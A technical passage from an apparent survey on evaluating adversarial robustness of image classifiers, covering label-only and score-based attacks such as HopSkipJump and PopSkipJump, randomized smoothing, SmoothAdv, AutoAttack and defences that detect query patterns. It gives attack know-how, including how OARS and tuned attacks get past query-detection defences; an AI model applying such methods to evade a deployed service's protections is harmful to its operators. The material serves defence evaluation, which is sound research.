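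Several defences mislead attackers by distorting the scores without changing the label. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that returns scores chosen to lead the attack away from the network's real weaknesses. At an l-infinity limit of 12.75/255, Square Attack with 1,000 queries succeeded on 99.38% of images against an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 30.71% with the defence. At an l2 limit of 1.0, the rate fell from 87.76% to 4.15%.

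This defence returns the same label as the undefended network for every image. HSJA would therefore receive the same answers with or without the defence, and its success rate would not change. The adversarial examples remain, and the defence only makes them harder to find from scores. The results against adaptive attacks are also inconclusive. On an ImageNet network, two adaptive versions of Square Attack succeeded on 24.04% and 30.12% of images, compared with 33.83% for the ordinary version. An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is weak evidence of what a well-informed attacker could do.

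The same experiment shows a problem with reporting the average number of queries. Under l-infinity, successful runs took 112 queries on average without the defence and only 11 with it. The average fell because the defence stopped most of the longer runs from succeeding, which left mainly the easiest images in the average. Reporting the success rate at several query budgets avoids this problem because failed runs stay in the denominator.

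### What changes the cost of an attack

The starting image matters most when the budget is small. A targeted attack must start from an image of the chosen class, which is usually much further from the original than a noisy version of it would be. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, targeted HSJA had a median l2 distance of 2.53 after 1,000 queries, compared with 0.56 for untargeted HSJA. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 0.21 and 0.13. Chen and colleagues warn that a poor starting image can also trap the search near a bad local minimum.

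HSJA can start from any misclassified image, so an evaluator can try several. Each new start uses part of the query budget, though, and the distance falls fastest in the early iterations. An evaluator who has the model's weights could instead start from an adversarial example that AutoPGD found with a perturbation slightly larger than epsilon.

Larger images make the normal harder to estimate. An ImageNet image with 150,528 values has 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The flat-boundary calculation above puts an estimate from 100 probes about 89 degrees from the true normal, and matching the accuracy on CIFAR-10 would take 49 times as many probes. The number of queries need not rise by the same factor, because larger images also allow longer l2 perturbations with the same average change per value. After 1,000 queries, untargeted HSJA had a median l2 distance of 9.75 on ImageNet, which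 is about 6.4 colour steps per value if spread evenly, compared with 2.6 steps on CIFAR-10. After 20,000 queries, both were about 0.6 steps.

Robust training moves the boundary further from the original image. More queries help HSJA approach the boundary, but no number of queries will produce a success if the boundary lies outside epsilon in every direction. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at an l-infinity limit of 0.3, HSJA with 50,000 queries succeeded on 11.0% of images, while a white-box attack similar to PGD succeeded on 7.4%.

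Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude from their CIFAR-10 results that adversarial training adds only limited robustness and mainly makes the attacker spend more queries. This conclusion is less certain than it looks because they set epsilon to 3, six times the usual l2 limit of 0.5. At that size, HSJA succeeds on every image with or without adversarial training. At 5,000 queries, the mean distance was 0.75 with adversarial training and 0.41 without it, a difference that could determine whether many attacks succeed at the usual limit.

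Extra queries sometimes add little to an attack's success rate. Djilani and colleagues doubled the query budgets of two attacks that combine queries with substitute networks. Against a robust ImageNet network, the success rate of one rose from 13.76% to 14.05%, and that of the other rose from 32.67% to 37.79%. The second gain, about five percentage points, is larger than many of the differences between published defences, although Djilani and colleagues call the effect of extra queries negligible.

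### What one query to a smoothed classifier costs

A smoothed classifier votes over n noisy copies of the image, so each query takes n evaluations instead of the one an ordinary network needs. Cohen and colleagues' time of 15 seconds for about 100,000 evaluations gives a rough idea of the running time. The table applies that rate to a single image attacked with 10,000 queries.

| Noisy copies per query | Network evaluations | Time on one graphics card |
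|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 10,000 | 1.5 seconds |
| 100 | 1 million | 2.5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 25 minutes |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 4.2 hours |
| 100,000 | 1 billion | 42 hours |

With 1,000 copies per query, attacking 1,000 test images would take about 17 days. Using fewer copies, queries or images would save time, but each reduction has a drawback. Fewer copies make the labels more random, which can cause errors in HSJA's binary search. A variant called PopSkipJump addresses this problem. Fewer queries weaken the attack, and fewer images make the measured success rate less precise.

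An outside attacker on a commercial service faces a query limit or a charge per query, while the service supplies the compute for the noisy copies. An evaluator who runs the defence locally has no query limit and can use gradients, but must supply the compute for every evaluation. AutoPGD with 100 iterations and 20 averaged gradients per step needs about 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network, far fewer than the 10 million evaluations in the table.

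A fair comparison of attacks on a smoothed classifier should therefore report both queries and network evaluations. HSJA may need few queries but very many network evaluations. It can still be worth running because, as *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) points out, black-box attacks may succeed where a defence has masked its gradients.

### Rate limits and defences that remember queries

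A limit on queries per minute may only delay an attack. Chen and colleagues cite Google's image service, which at the time allowed 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, an attacker could send 10,672 queries, enough for 28 iterations, in about six minutes. Capping the total number of queries per account would be a stronger obstacle, but an attacker can open several accounts.

Other defences look for the pattern of queries that an attack produces. HSJA sends hundreds of nearly identical images in each iteration, which few ordinary users would do. Early defences of this kind kept a separate record for each account. Blacklight, a later one, rejects any image that is too similar to an earlier one, regardless of who sent either, and compares short fingerprints of the images to stay fast. The OARS attack uses these rejections as feedback and adjusts its queries until they pass.

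Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested HSJA against such defences on CIFAR-10, with up to 5,000 queries and the same epsilon of 3. On the network with standard training, Blacklight reduced HSJA's success rate from 100% to 15%. OARS raised it to 50%, and the team's own tuned version of HSJA, which adjusts the length and number of probes and the step size, raised it to 78%. The comparison may be unfair to OARS, because the team's test setup returned ordinary labels instead of the explicit rejections that OARS relies on.

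They also built a defence that uses a second neural network to recognise related queries. It answers suspicious queries with the second most likely class, so the attacker cannot easily tell that they were flagged. With a fixed detection threshold, default HSJA succeeded on 7% of images and the tuned attack on 85%. When the attack and defence both learned during the test, the attack's best success rate was 23%. Accuracy on ordinary queries fell by less than half a percentage point.

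These results depend on whether the attack or the defence adapted last. OARS succeeded on 50% of images against a version of the defence trained against other attacks, the same rate as against Blacklight. Retraining the defence against OARS reduced this to 5%.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that defences of this kind are necessary, because HSJA will eventually find close adversarial examples for any adversarially trained network that always returns its actual prediction. The argument does not extend to images with a certified radius larger than epsilon, because the certificate guarantees that no adversarial example exists within epsilon.

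A defence that remembers queries gives no such guarantee. It protects a service from people who search for adversarial examples by querying it, as its developers acknowledge, but those examples still exist. An attacker who finds one by other means, such as using leaked weights or attacking a similar network, can submit it as a single query without a suspicious history. A low HSJA success rate against such a service is therefore not evidence of high robust accuracy.

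## Adapting the attacks to smoothed and randomised classifiers

AutoPGD, ACG and HopSkipJump all assume that an image gets the same loss, gradient and label every time, which isn't true of a randomised classifier. A smoothed classifier adds another difficulty because its prediction depends on noisy copies of the image and hardly at all on how the base network classifies the image itself. If an attack doesn't account for either one of these facts, its failure is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

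### Why attacks on the base classifier miss

The simplest approach is to run AutoPGD on the base network f and submit the resulting image to the smoothed classifier. This often fails because the smoothed classifier evaluates f on noisy copies of the image, which are almost never close to it. At σ = 0.25, a typical noisy copy is about 13.9 away in l2 distance. Suppose f is wrong only within a distance of 1 of some point. An attack that reaches the point fools f, but almost all the noisy copies fall outside that region, so the smoothed classifier still returns the correct label.

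Smoothing moves the decision boundary of f where it is curved. If the boundary were flat, the smoothed classifier would have the same one, and a single attack would test both. Maho and colleagues show that smoothing pushes the boundary away from an image where the wrong class's region bulges towards it, and pulls the boundary closer where the correct class's region bulges outwards. On one ImageNet image, they followed the direction of an adversarial example for f and did not reach the smoothed boundary until about 4.0 further on.

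### The SmoothAdv objective

SmoothAdv, the attack in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, targets the vote itself. For a changed image x′ and Gaussian noise ε, the support for the correct class y is

P(f(x′ + ε) = y) = E[1 if y has the highest logit at x′ + ε, otherwise 0].

An attacker wants to make this small, but the quantity in brackets jumps between 0 and 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Salman and colleagues replace it with F(x′ + ε)_y, the softmax probability that the network gives the correct class. Since the logarithm doesn't change which image is best, minimising the average probability is the same as solving

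SmoothAdv: maximise −log E[F(x′ + ε)_y].

Multiplying the logits by a large constant would bring the softmax closer to a real vote but make the problem harder to optimise. Salman and colleagues leave open whether an intermediate constant would strengthen the attack.

A similar-looking objective averages the losses instead:

Averaged losses: maximise E[−log F(x′ + ε)_y].

The two formulas differ only in whether the average or the logarithm comes first, but they can rank images differently. The table shows two candidate images, with four noisy copies of each, in a two-class problem.

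| | Probability of the correct class on each copy | Votes for the correct class | SmoothAdv loss | Averaged losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0 of 4 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Image B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.0001 | 3 of 4 | 0.39 | 2.38 |

Only image A fools the smoothed classifier, but image B has the higher average loss because one of its noisy copies has a very large loss.

The gradients have the same problem. If p is the correct class's probability on one copy, a small reduction in that class's lead raises the averaged losses in proportion to 1 − p and the SmoothAdv loss in proportion to p(1 − p). Averaging the losses therefore gives the most weight to copies that are already misclassified, while SmoothAdv gives the most to copies near p = 0.5, where the vote is about to change. Salman and colleagues report that Cohen and colleagues tried attacks that average the losses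 and found them ineffective.

In practice, SmoothAdv averages F over m noisy copies of the input and computes the gradient of the negative logarithm of that average. This gradient is biased for finite m because the logarithm is nonlinear, but it converges to the true gradient as m grows.

Salman and colleagues tested SmoothAdv with 20 steps of PGD on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. With one noisy copy per step (m = 1), it was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network. The two objectives are identical at m = 1, so SmoothAdv has no advantage there, and its gradient is very noisy. The attack grew stronger with more copies, with no noticeable gain beyond about 128. Attacking the smoothed classifier with too few samples can therefore be less effective than attacking the base network.

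They also tried an estimate that needs no gradients of the network:

(1/m) Σ (εᵢ/σ²) F(x′ + εᵢ)_y.

This estimator is unbiased and works even if the network returns only labels. In practice it was weak, probably because its variance is too high. It has nearly the same form as HopSkipJump's estimate of the boundary normal, which also has to recover a single direction in 3,072 dimensions from random probes.

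Salman and colleagues report that the certified accuracy of the networks they trained against SmoothAdv is higher than the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' networks under a SmoothAdv attack with 128 copies. The certified figure is a lower limit on the first group's robust accuracy and the attacked figure is an upper limit on the second's, so a stronger attack could not reverse the order. However, abstentions count as errors under attack, which qualifies the comparison.

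### Averaging gradients in AutoPGD and ACG

SmoothAdv is closely related to expectation over transformation (EOT). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, applies EOT to classifiers that transform their input at random. If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))].

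An attacker can therefore draw several transformations, compute a gradient for each and follow the average. Averaging gradients of the cross-entropy loss gives the averaged-losses objective. SmoothAdv instead averages the class probabilities before taking the logarithm.

For AutoPGD, an evaluator can build SmoothAdv into the classifier instead of rewriting the attack. The evaluator writes a function that classifies m noisy copies, averages their softmax probabilities and returns the logarithms of the averages as if they were logits. The cross-entropy loss on this output equals the SmoothAdv loss, and the DLR and CW losses work on it too. ACG uses the same gradient for both its current direction and the coefficient β.

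The number of gradient evaluations is proportional to the number of copies. With 100 steps and 20 copies per step, either attack needs 2,000 evaluations per image in each run. *Learn2Perturb* (2020), which proposes a defence that adds noise inside the network, used 80 copies per PGD step, which would mean 8,000 evaluations over 100 steps. The 128 copies that SmoothAdv needed would mean 12,800. If a gradient takes about three times as long as a plain prediction, attacking the whole CIFAR-10 test set at the speed of Cohen and colleagues' graphics card would take about 2.5 hours with 20 copies and 16 hours with 128.

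Increasing the number of copies from 20 to 80 only halves the error. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) also points out that EOT improves the gradient estimate at the current image but gives no information about the gradient a short distance away. This limit matters most for defences with random weights or activations. With Gaussian smoothing, the copies are spread around the image, so their average gradient already reflects the gradient nearby.

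After the attack, the evaluator must check that the final image fools the smoothed classifier. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) suggests running CERTIFY on the adversarial image as a strict check. If CERTIFY returns a wrong class with a positive radius, the attack has very probably changed the ideal classifier's prediction, and the radius measures how robust the wrong prediction is to further perturbation.

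### What noise does to the step size and to β

The effects described here are inferred from the two algorithms' rules, not from experiments. AutoPGD halves its step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, but when the noise is redrawn at every step, it can only compare estimates of the loss. If each step raises the true loss by half the standard deviation of one estimate, only about 64% of steps will appear to raise it, so AutoPGD is likely to halve the step size even though every step made progress. For 75% of steps to appear to raise the loss, the true gain per step has to be about as large as the standard deviation.

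Noise also distorts AutoPGD's record of the best image. The highest of 100 equally good estimates is typically about 2.5 standard deviations too high. After one lucky estimate, later images may fail to beat the record even if they are better, which triggers the other halving condition. AutoPGD then returns to the image with the lucky estimate and continues with a shorter step.

In ACG, the noise enters β through the difference between two successive gradients. When steps are short, the true gradients are nearly equal, so the difference is mostly sampling error. If the errors in the two gradients are independent and spread over many dimensions, they are nearly orthogonal. The numerator and denominator of β are then both close to the squared length of one error, so β is close to 1.

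With β near 1 at every step, each new direction is roughly the sum of all the earlier gradient estimates. ACG would then behave like gradient ascent with very high momentum. This could cancel some of the noise, but it would also keep gradients from images the search has left, and the directions would no longer be conjugate. If the errors are concentrated in a few dimensions, the denominator can instead come close to zero and make β very large.

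One remedy is to draw the noise once and reuse it at every step. Salman and colleagues do this when they train against SmoothAdv and suggest that it stabilises the attack. This makes the loss deterministic, so AutoPGD's comparisons are exact and the errors in successive gradients largely cancel in β. However, the attack may find an image that fools the classifier only with those noise vectors, so the final check needs fresh noise.

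### AutoAttack on randomised defences

Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack for three of the six randomised networks they tested in 2020. On those three, AutoPGD averaged 20 gradients per step and used the untargeted cross-entropy and DLR losses. Square Attack kept a change only if it lowered the average score difference over 20 evaluations, and ran for 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000 to save time. They left out FAB on these networks because it returns images very close to the decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct label.

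The table shows their results at 8/255 on six CIFAR-10 networks from papers by Wang and colleagues (2019), Yang and colleagues (2019) and Grathwohl and colleagues (2020). JEM is Grathwohl and colleagues' energy-based model, which also scores how likely an image is.

| Defence | Clean | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
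| Wang, ensemble | 82.39% | 48.81% | 49.37% | 78.61% | 45.56% | 51.48% |
| Yang, with adversarial training | 84.9% | 30.1% | 31.9% | – | 26.3% | 52.8% |
| Yang, without it | 87.2% | 21.5% | 24.3% | – | 18.2% | 40.8% |
| Grathwohl, JEM-10 | 90.99% | 11.69% | 15.88% | 79.32% | 9.92% | 47.6% |
| Grathwohl, JEM-1 | 92.31% | 9.15% | 13.85% | 79.25% | 8.15% | 41.8% |
| Grathwohl, JEM-0 | 92.82% | 7.19% | 12.63% | 73.12% | 6.36% | 19.8% |

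AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in every case, including three further tests of the JEM networks at 4/255. The drop was more than ten percentage points in seven of the nine tests. The cross-entropy loss worked slightly better than the DLR loss in every test, whereas targeted DLR was the most dependable on deterministic networks. Square Attack alone would have made the JEM networks appear highly robust.

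Croce and Hein tested the JEM models without averaging. They attacked JEM-0 with the ordinary deterministic attacks and reused the adversarial images on the other two models, because the random component had little influence. The randomness therefore did not produce the high figures in the original paper.

If averaging does not strengthen an attack, the reason can be hard to identify. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) reports that AutoAttack's EOT version did not weaken a defence that perturbs each input at random, and notes that EOT is not guaranteed to overcome every kind of randomness. The randomness may not have hindered the attack, or 20 samples may have been too few. Repeating the attack with 80 or 128 samples would help distinguish these explanations.

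None of the networks in Croce and Hein's table is a certified smoothed classifier. Their version of AutoPGD also averages gradients of the loss, so on a smoothed classifier it would optimise the objective that Salman and colleagues advise against.

### How random labels mislead HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump finds the decision boundary by binary search, and a single wrong label can make the search miss it. Suppose the boundary lies a quarter of the way from the original image to the misclassified one. The search first tests the midpoint, which is misclassified. If a random error makes the midpoint look correctly classified, the search keeps the half farther from the original and ends at the midpoint, twice as far from the original as the boundary. Nearly all the probes around this point then have the same true label, so they give almost no information about the boundary's normal.

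Even if only 5% of labels are wrong at random, about 60% of the l2 version's 18-query searches on CIFAR-10 contain at least one error.

The probes that estimate the normal are also unreliable, because HopSkipJump makes them extremely short. Near the boundary of a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25, the probability of the correct class changes by at most about 1.6 per unit of distance. At a distance of 1 from the original image, HopSkipJump's probes have length 1/3,072, so each changes the probability by at most about 0.0005. If the classifier answers from one noisy copy, its label on each probe is close to a coin flip, whatever the probe's direction.

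*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) redesigned the attack for classifiers of this kind. It assumes that the probability of the correct class follows an S-shaped curve along the search line, with an unknown centre, steepness and rate of random errors. It starts by treating all combinations of these three values as equally likely, and queries the point whose label should give the most information about them. After each query it updates the probabilities, so a wrong label shifts the estimate without ruling out the true boundary. It stops when further searching would use more queries than it would save in the next stage.

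The next stage estimates the normal. PopSkipJump calculates how many probes it needs to match the accuracy that HopSkipJump would have on a deterministic classifier:

n ≈ (C² / (1 − C²)) × (d − 1) / α².

Here C is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true normals that HopSkipJump would achieve, d is the number of values in the image, and α measures how strongly the labels depend on which side of the boundary a probe falls. For a sharp boundary with a share q of wrong labels, α is proportional to 1 − 2q, so n grows as 1/(1 − 2q)². PopSkipJump needs 1.23 times as many probes with 5% wrong labels as it does without noise, 25 times as many with 40%, and 2,500 times as many with 49%.

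PopSkipJump also uses much longer probes, about half the current distance to the original image on CIFAR-10. Longer probes matter a great deal on noisy networks because they change the label probabilities more, though they made little difference to HopSkipJump's results on deterministic networks.

### PopSkipJump's results

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how much noise HopSkipJump can tolerate by changing labels at random on an MNIST network. The table gives the median distance relative to HopSkipJump without noise, with the median number of queries in brackets. "Three votes" means the attack repeats each query three times and takes the majority.

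| Labels changed | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, three votes | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 (12,844) | 0.97 (38,532) | 0.98 (14,270) |
| 5% | 3.54 (13,333) | 1.23 (42,009) | 1.03 (17,856) |
| 10% | 6.02 (13,108) | 2.16 (40,813) | 1.07 (17,931) |

An evaluator using only HopSkipJump would have concluded that changing a tenth of the labels makes the network six times as robust. PopSkipJump used about a quarter more queries and found adversarial directions almost as good as before.

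Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then tested 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with several kinds of randomness, including dropout (switching off random parts of the network), random cropping and resizing, and Gaussian noise on the input. PopSkipJump reached about the same distances against these defences as HopSkipJump did on the deterministic network. They conclude that the defences add almost no robustness against attacks that use only labels. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) class the original HopSkipJump as ineffective against randomised pre-processing in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*.

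Two details of the experiment limit this conclusion. The attack could need a million queries at high noise levels, which would be an obstacle for an outsider. The distances also depend on the true class probabilities, which an outsider could not measure. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used them to find where the attack's direction crosses the boundary, because the image that PopSkipJump returns may lie slightly on the correct side. An evaluator should therefore extend the perturbation a little and check the result with a large vote.

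PopSkipJump queried single noisy answers rather than a majority vote. A majority vote over unlimited noisy answers is the ideal smoothed classifier, and it has the same decision boundary as the noisy classifier. An evaluator who has the base network can therefore run PopSkipJump on individual noisy copies of the input and let the attack set how many to use at each point. Using a fixed number everywhere is wasteful, since points far from the boundary need few copies. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' tests, HopSkipJump with repeated queries needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump to reach the same distance, although longer probes closed much of the gap.

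### HopSkipJump, SurFree and RayS on ImageNet

Maho and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers with label-only attacks that they did not adapt to noise. They ran HopSkipJump, SurFree and RayS on 200 ImageNet images with up to 2,000 queries each. SurFree uses the geometry of the boundary instead of estimating its normal, and RayS searches along promising directions. They smoothed an ordinary ResNet-50 with σ = 0.05 or 0.15, and a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images with σ = 0.25. Smoothing lowered clean accuracy by about 3% at σ = 0.05 and by about 12% at σ = 0.15 and σ = 0.25.

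The attacks' perturbations were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. Part of this gap comes from the certificates, since even 100,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.05 certify a radius of only 0.19. Another part comes from the attacks' small budgets. In Chen and colleagues' tests on an undefended ImageNet network, HopSkipJump's median distance after 20,000 queries was about a tenth of its distance after 1,000. The nearest adversarial examples could lie anywhere between the certified radius and the distance the attacks reached, so the certificates may understate the true robustness by less than a factor of 30.

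Surprisingly, all three attacks needed larger perturbations when the classifier voted over fewer noisy copies. Maho and colleagues explain that voting over few copies makes labels near the boundary more random, which scatters the results of the binary search. HopSkipJump sometimes crashed because all its probes received the same label. RayS, which depends least on binary search, was affected least. Maho and colleagues conclude that a practical defence needs only a few copies and a little noise.

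This happens mostly because the attacks fail to adapt. Changing the number of copies does not move the ideal classifier's boundary, and the crashes indicate that the search is broken. PopSkipJump's results suggest that a search designed for random labels would restore much of the attacks' lost effectiveness. White-box results also show the opposite trend to Maho and colleagues' results. When Salman and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with SmoothAdv, accuracy under attack rose with the number of votes because the classifier abstained less often.

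With fewer copies, an image has to lie further beyond the boundary to fool the classifier in, say, 80% of attempts, which is a small but real obstacle for an attacker. For a flat boundary and σ = 0.15, Maho and colleagues' formula puts the extra distance at about 0.045 with ten copies and 0.016 with a hundred. They also found that requiring 80% made only a slight difference. Noisy labels may still stop an outside attacker with a tight query limit by disrupting the search, but that isn't evidence that adversarial examples are far away.

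### Taking the randomness out

An evaluator can avoid the problem of random labels by fixing the noise. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) does this by resetting the random seed before every prediction, so that the smoothed classifier adds the same noise vectors each time. The researchers attacked the random and fixed versions with PGD on CIFAR-10. The two versions' robust accuracies converged at about five noisy copies of each image, far below the 100 commonly used for prediction.

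They infer that the robustness comes from combining predictions at many nearby points rather than from the unpredictability of the noise. The comparison supports this, but it used the attack that Cohen and colleagues described, which averages the losses. A stronger attack might lower both curves, so their convergence does not show that either measured robust accuracy is close to the true value.

Lucas and colleagues made the same comparison for two other defences. The fixed and random versions of an energy-based defence had nearly identical robustness, which fits Croce and Hein's finding that randomness mattered little in the JEM networks. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, had 67% robust accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise. With three patterns, it matched the random version. The 21-point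 difference between one fixed pattern and fresh noise could be real robustness, or it could reflect the difficulty of attacking a target that changes between steps.

A fixed seed makes AutoPGD's loss comparisons exact and HopSkipJump's binary search consistent. It also stops an attacker from succeeding just by resubmitting the same image. HopSkipJump's short probes are still unsuitable, because at the boundary of a fixed vote, usually only one noisy copy's label is about to change. Very short probes would therefore measure the base network's boundary near that copy instead of the smoothed boundary. This inference from how the vote works suggests using PopSkipJump's longer probes even when the labels are not random.

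The certificate also does not cover the fixed classifier. With a single noisy copy, this classifier is the base network applied to an image with a constant pattern added, without any smoothing. With 100 copies, it is closer to the ideal smoothed classifier, but the two can still disagree near the decision boundary, so an adversarial image found with fixed noise needs a large vote with fresh noise to confirm it.

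## Why attack results can overstate robustness

An attack can miss an adversarial example because large logits reduce the gradient to zero, the defence masks its gradients in some other way, random labels make a binary search go wrong, or the query budget runs out. Evaluators also make mistakes, such as choosing a loss that doesn't measure success, using too few steps or noise samples, attacking the wrong part of the system, or relying on adversarial examples made for a different network.

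### What went wrong in thirteen evaluations

The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 include examples of all these mistakes. Most of the original evaluations included adaptive attacks, but two did not and a third had no explicit adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues counted a defence as broken if they showed that its robust accuracy was well below the claimed figure, even if it was above zero.

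k-Winners-Take-All masks its gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, a tenth of them in the version that Tramèr and colleagues tested, and sets the rest to zero. A change of less than 0.1% to the image can alter which outputs survive, and the loss then jumps. Between jumps it is nearly flat. The gradient describes the slope of one flat stretch and contains no information about the jumps, which matter far more to an attacker.

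The k-Winners-Take-All developers had also tried adversarial examples made for a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transferred examples typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute the defence's claim of 50% robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies at each of 100 steps. The perturbations were about as large as epsilon, so the average smoothed over the jumps. This attack reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%.

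An unsuitable loss led to overstated robustness for a defence that adversarially trains one detector per class and returns the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its developers attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct detector's score is 5 and the best wrong one's is 2, a perturbation that adds 10 to both raises this loss from 2 to 12 without changing the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and maximised its lead over all the others, which reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

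One ensemble, whose developers had trained its members to disagree, appeared robust mostly because the developers attacked it with too few steps. They used ten steps of size ε/10. With these settings, an attack that starts from the original image can move a colour value to the edge of its allowed range only if all ten steps go in the same direction. The table shows how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 fell as Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

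| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

The different attack was Brendel and Bethge's, which, like HopSkipJump, starts from a misclassified image and works towards the original.

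Attacks on randomised defences need enough noise samples as well as enough steps. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Its original evaluation used several restarts but did not average gradients over the random deletions, so every restart followed equally noisy gradients. Averaging 40 gradients per step reduced robust accuracy from 35% to 15%. Mixup Inference blends the input with random other images. Its original evaluation averaged finished adversarial images from separate weak attacks. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the whole blending process at each step, robust accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the network without the defence.

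Attack results can overstate a defence's robustness when the attack targets only part of the system. One MNIST defence filters each image before classifying it. Its developers made adversarial examples for the classifier alone, and the filter then removed the perturbations. They claimed over 75% accuracy against changes to 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the filter and classifier together and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended network.

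### Can a program design adaptive attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automated tool can evaluate every defence comprehensively. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) tests how much of this evaluation can be automated.

Adaptive AutoAttack is a program that searches through techniques experts had used in earlier adaptive attacks. It first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack, by removing layers or replacing their gradients with smoother substitutes (BPDA). It then tries 64 combinations of attack, loss and settings on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, and repeats this with more images until one combination is left. Images that this attack fails on go into another round of the search, normally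 up to three rounds. Every adversarial example must also fool the original defence.

On ten of 24 defence settings, the program lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On five leading adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, it used only variants of AutoPGD and lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.08 points more than AutoAttack. Yao and colleagues also compared the program with three handmade attacks that were not in its list of techniques. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

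| Defence | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack | Handmade attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Hu and colleagues, rejects suspicious images | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
| Stutz and colleagues, rejects suspicious images | 77.64% | 39.54% | 31.6% |

In the last case, letting the program combine eight attacks instead of three reduced robust accuracy to 26.87%, below the result of the handmade attack. For k-Winners-Take-All, Yao and colleagues had removed the winning technique from the list, and the program found another that worked almost as well.

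The program can also overstate robustness. Against an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network at 4/255, it initially left robust accuracy at 63.56%, only slightly below AutoAttack's 64.91%. Yao and colleagues then raised the time limit for each attack from their usual 0.5 to 3 seconds per image to 30 seconds. Robust accuracy fell to 17.70%, but the final attack took 38 hours to run. The result at the usual limit had therefore overstated robust accuracy by at least 45.86 percentage points.

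These results show that a program can automate much of the trial and error in adapting an attack. They don't refute the claim by Tramèr and colleagues, because the program searches only among known techniques and a new defence may require a new one. Yao and colleagues say that experts are still needed to invent new kinds of attack.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

AutoAttack's limits showed again in 2024 with Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to each and feeds them all into one network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score every class, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores in three steps:

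1. For each layer, subtract the highest class score, so that the layer's favourite class scores zero.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. Sort each class's scores across the layers and return the third highest.

The rule stops one very confident layer from determining the result. It also makes each class's final score depend on a single layer, apart from the subtracted maxima. A small change to the image can change which layer is used, which may be why the gradients mislead an attacker.

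The evidence for the defence was unusually good. It withstood AutoAttack, and when its developers altered a blank image to maximise the score for a class such as "cat", the result looked like a cat. Adversarially trained networks often have such interpretable gradients, so this result seemed to be evidence against gradient masking.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the official code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255. They averaged each result over ten runs because the defence is random. In the table, the second, third and fourth PGD attacks each build on the attack in the row above.

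| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| AutoPGD without CrossMax, 100 gradients per step | 16.4% | 16.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while generating the adversarial images, then testing those images on the full defence. This is also a transfer attack, but much stronger than one from a separately trained network because only the combining rule differs. The final PGD attack used up to 400 steps and up to 100 gradients per step, and replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's loss.

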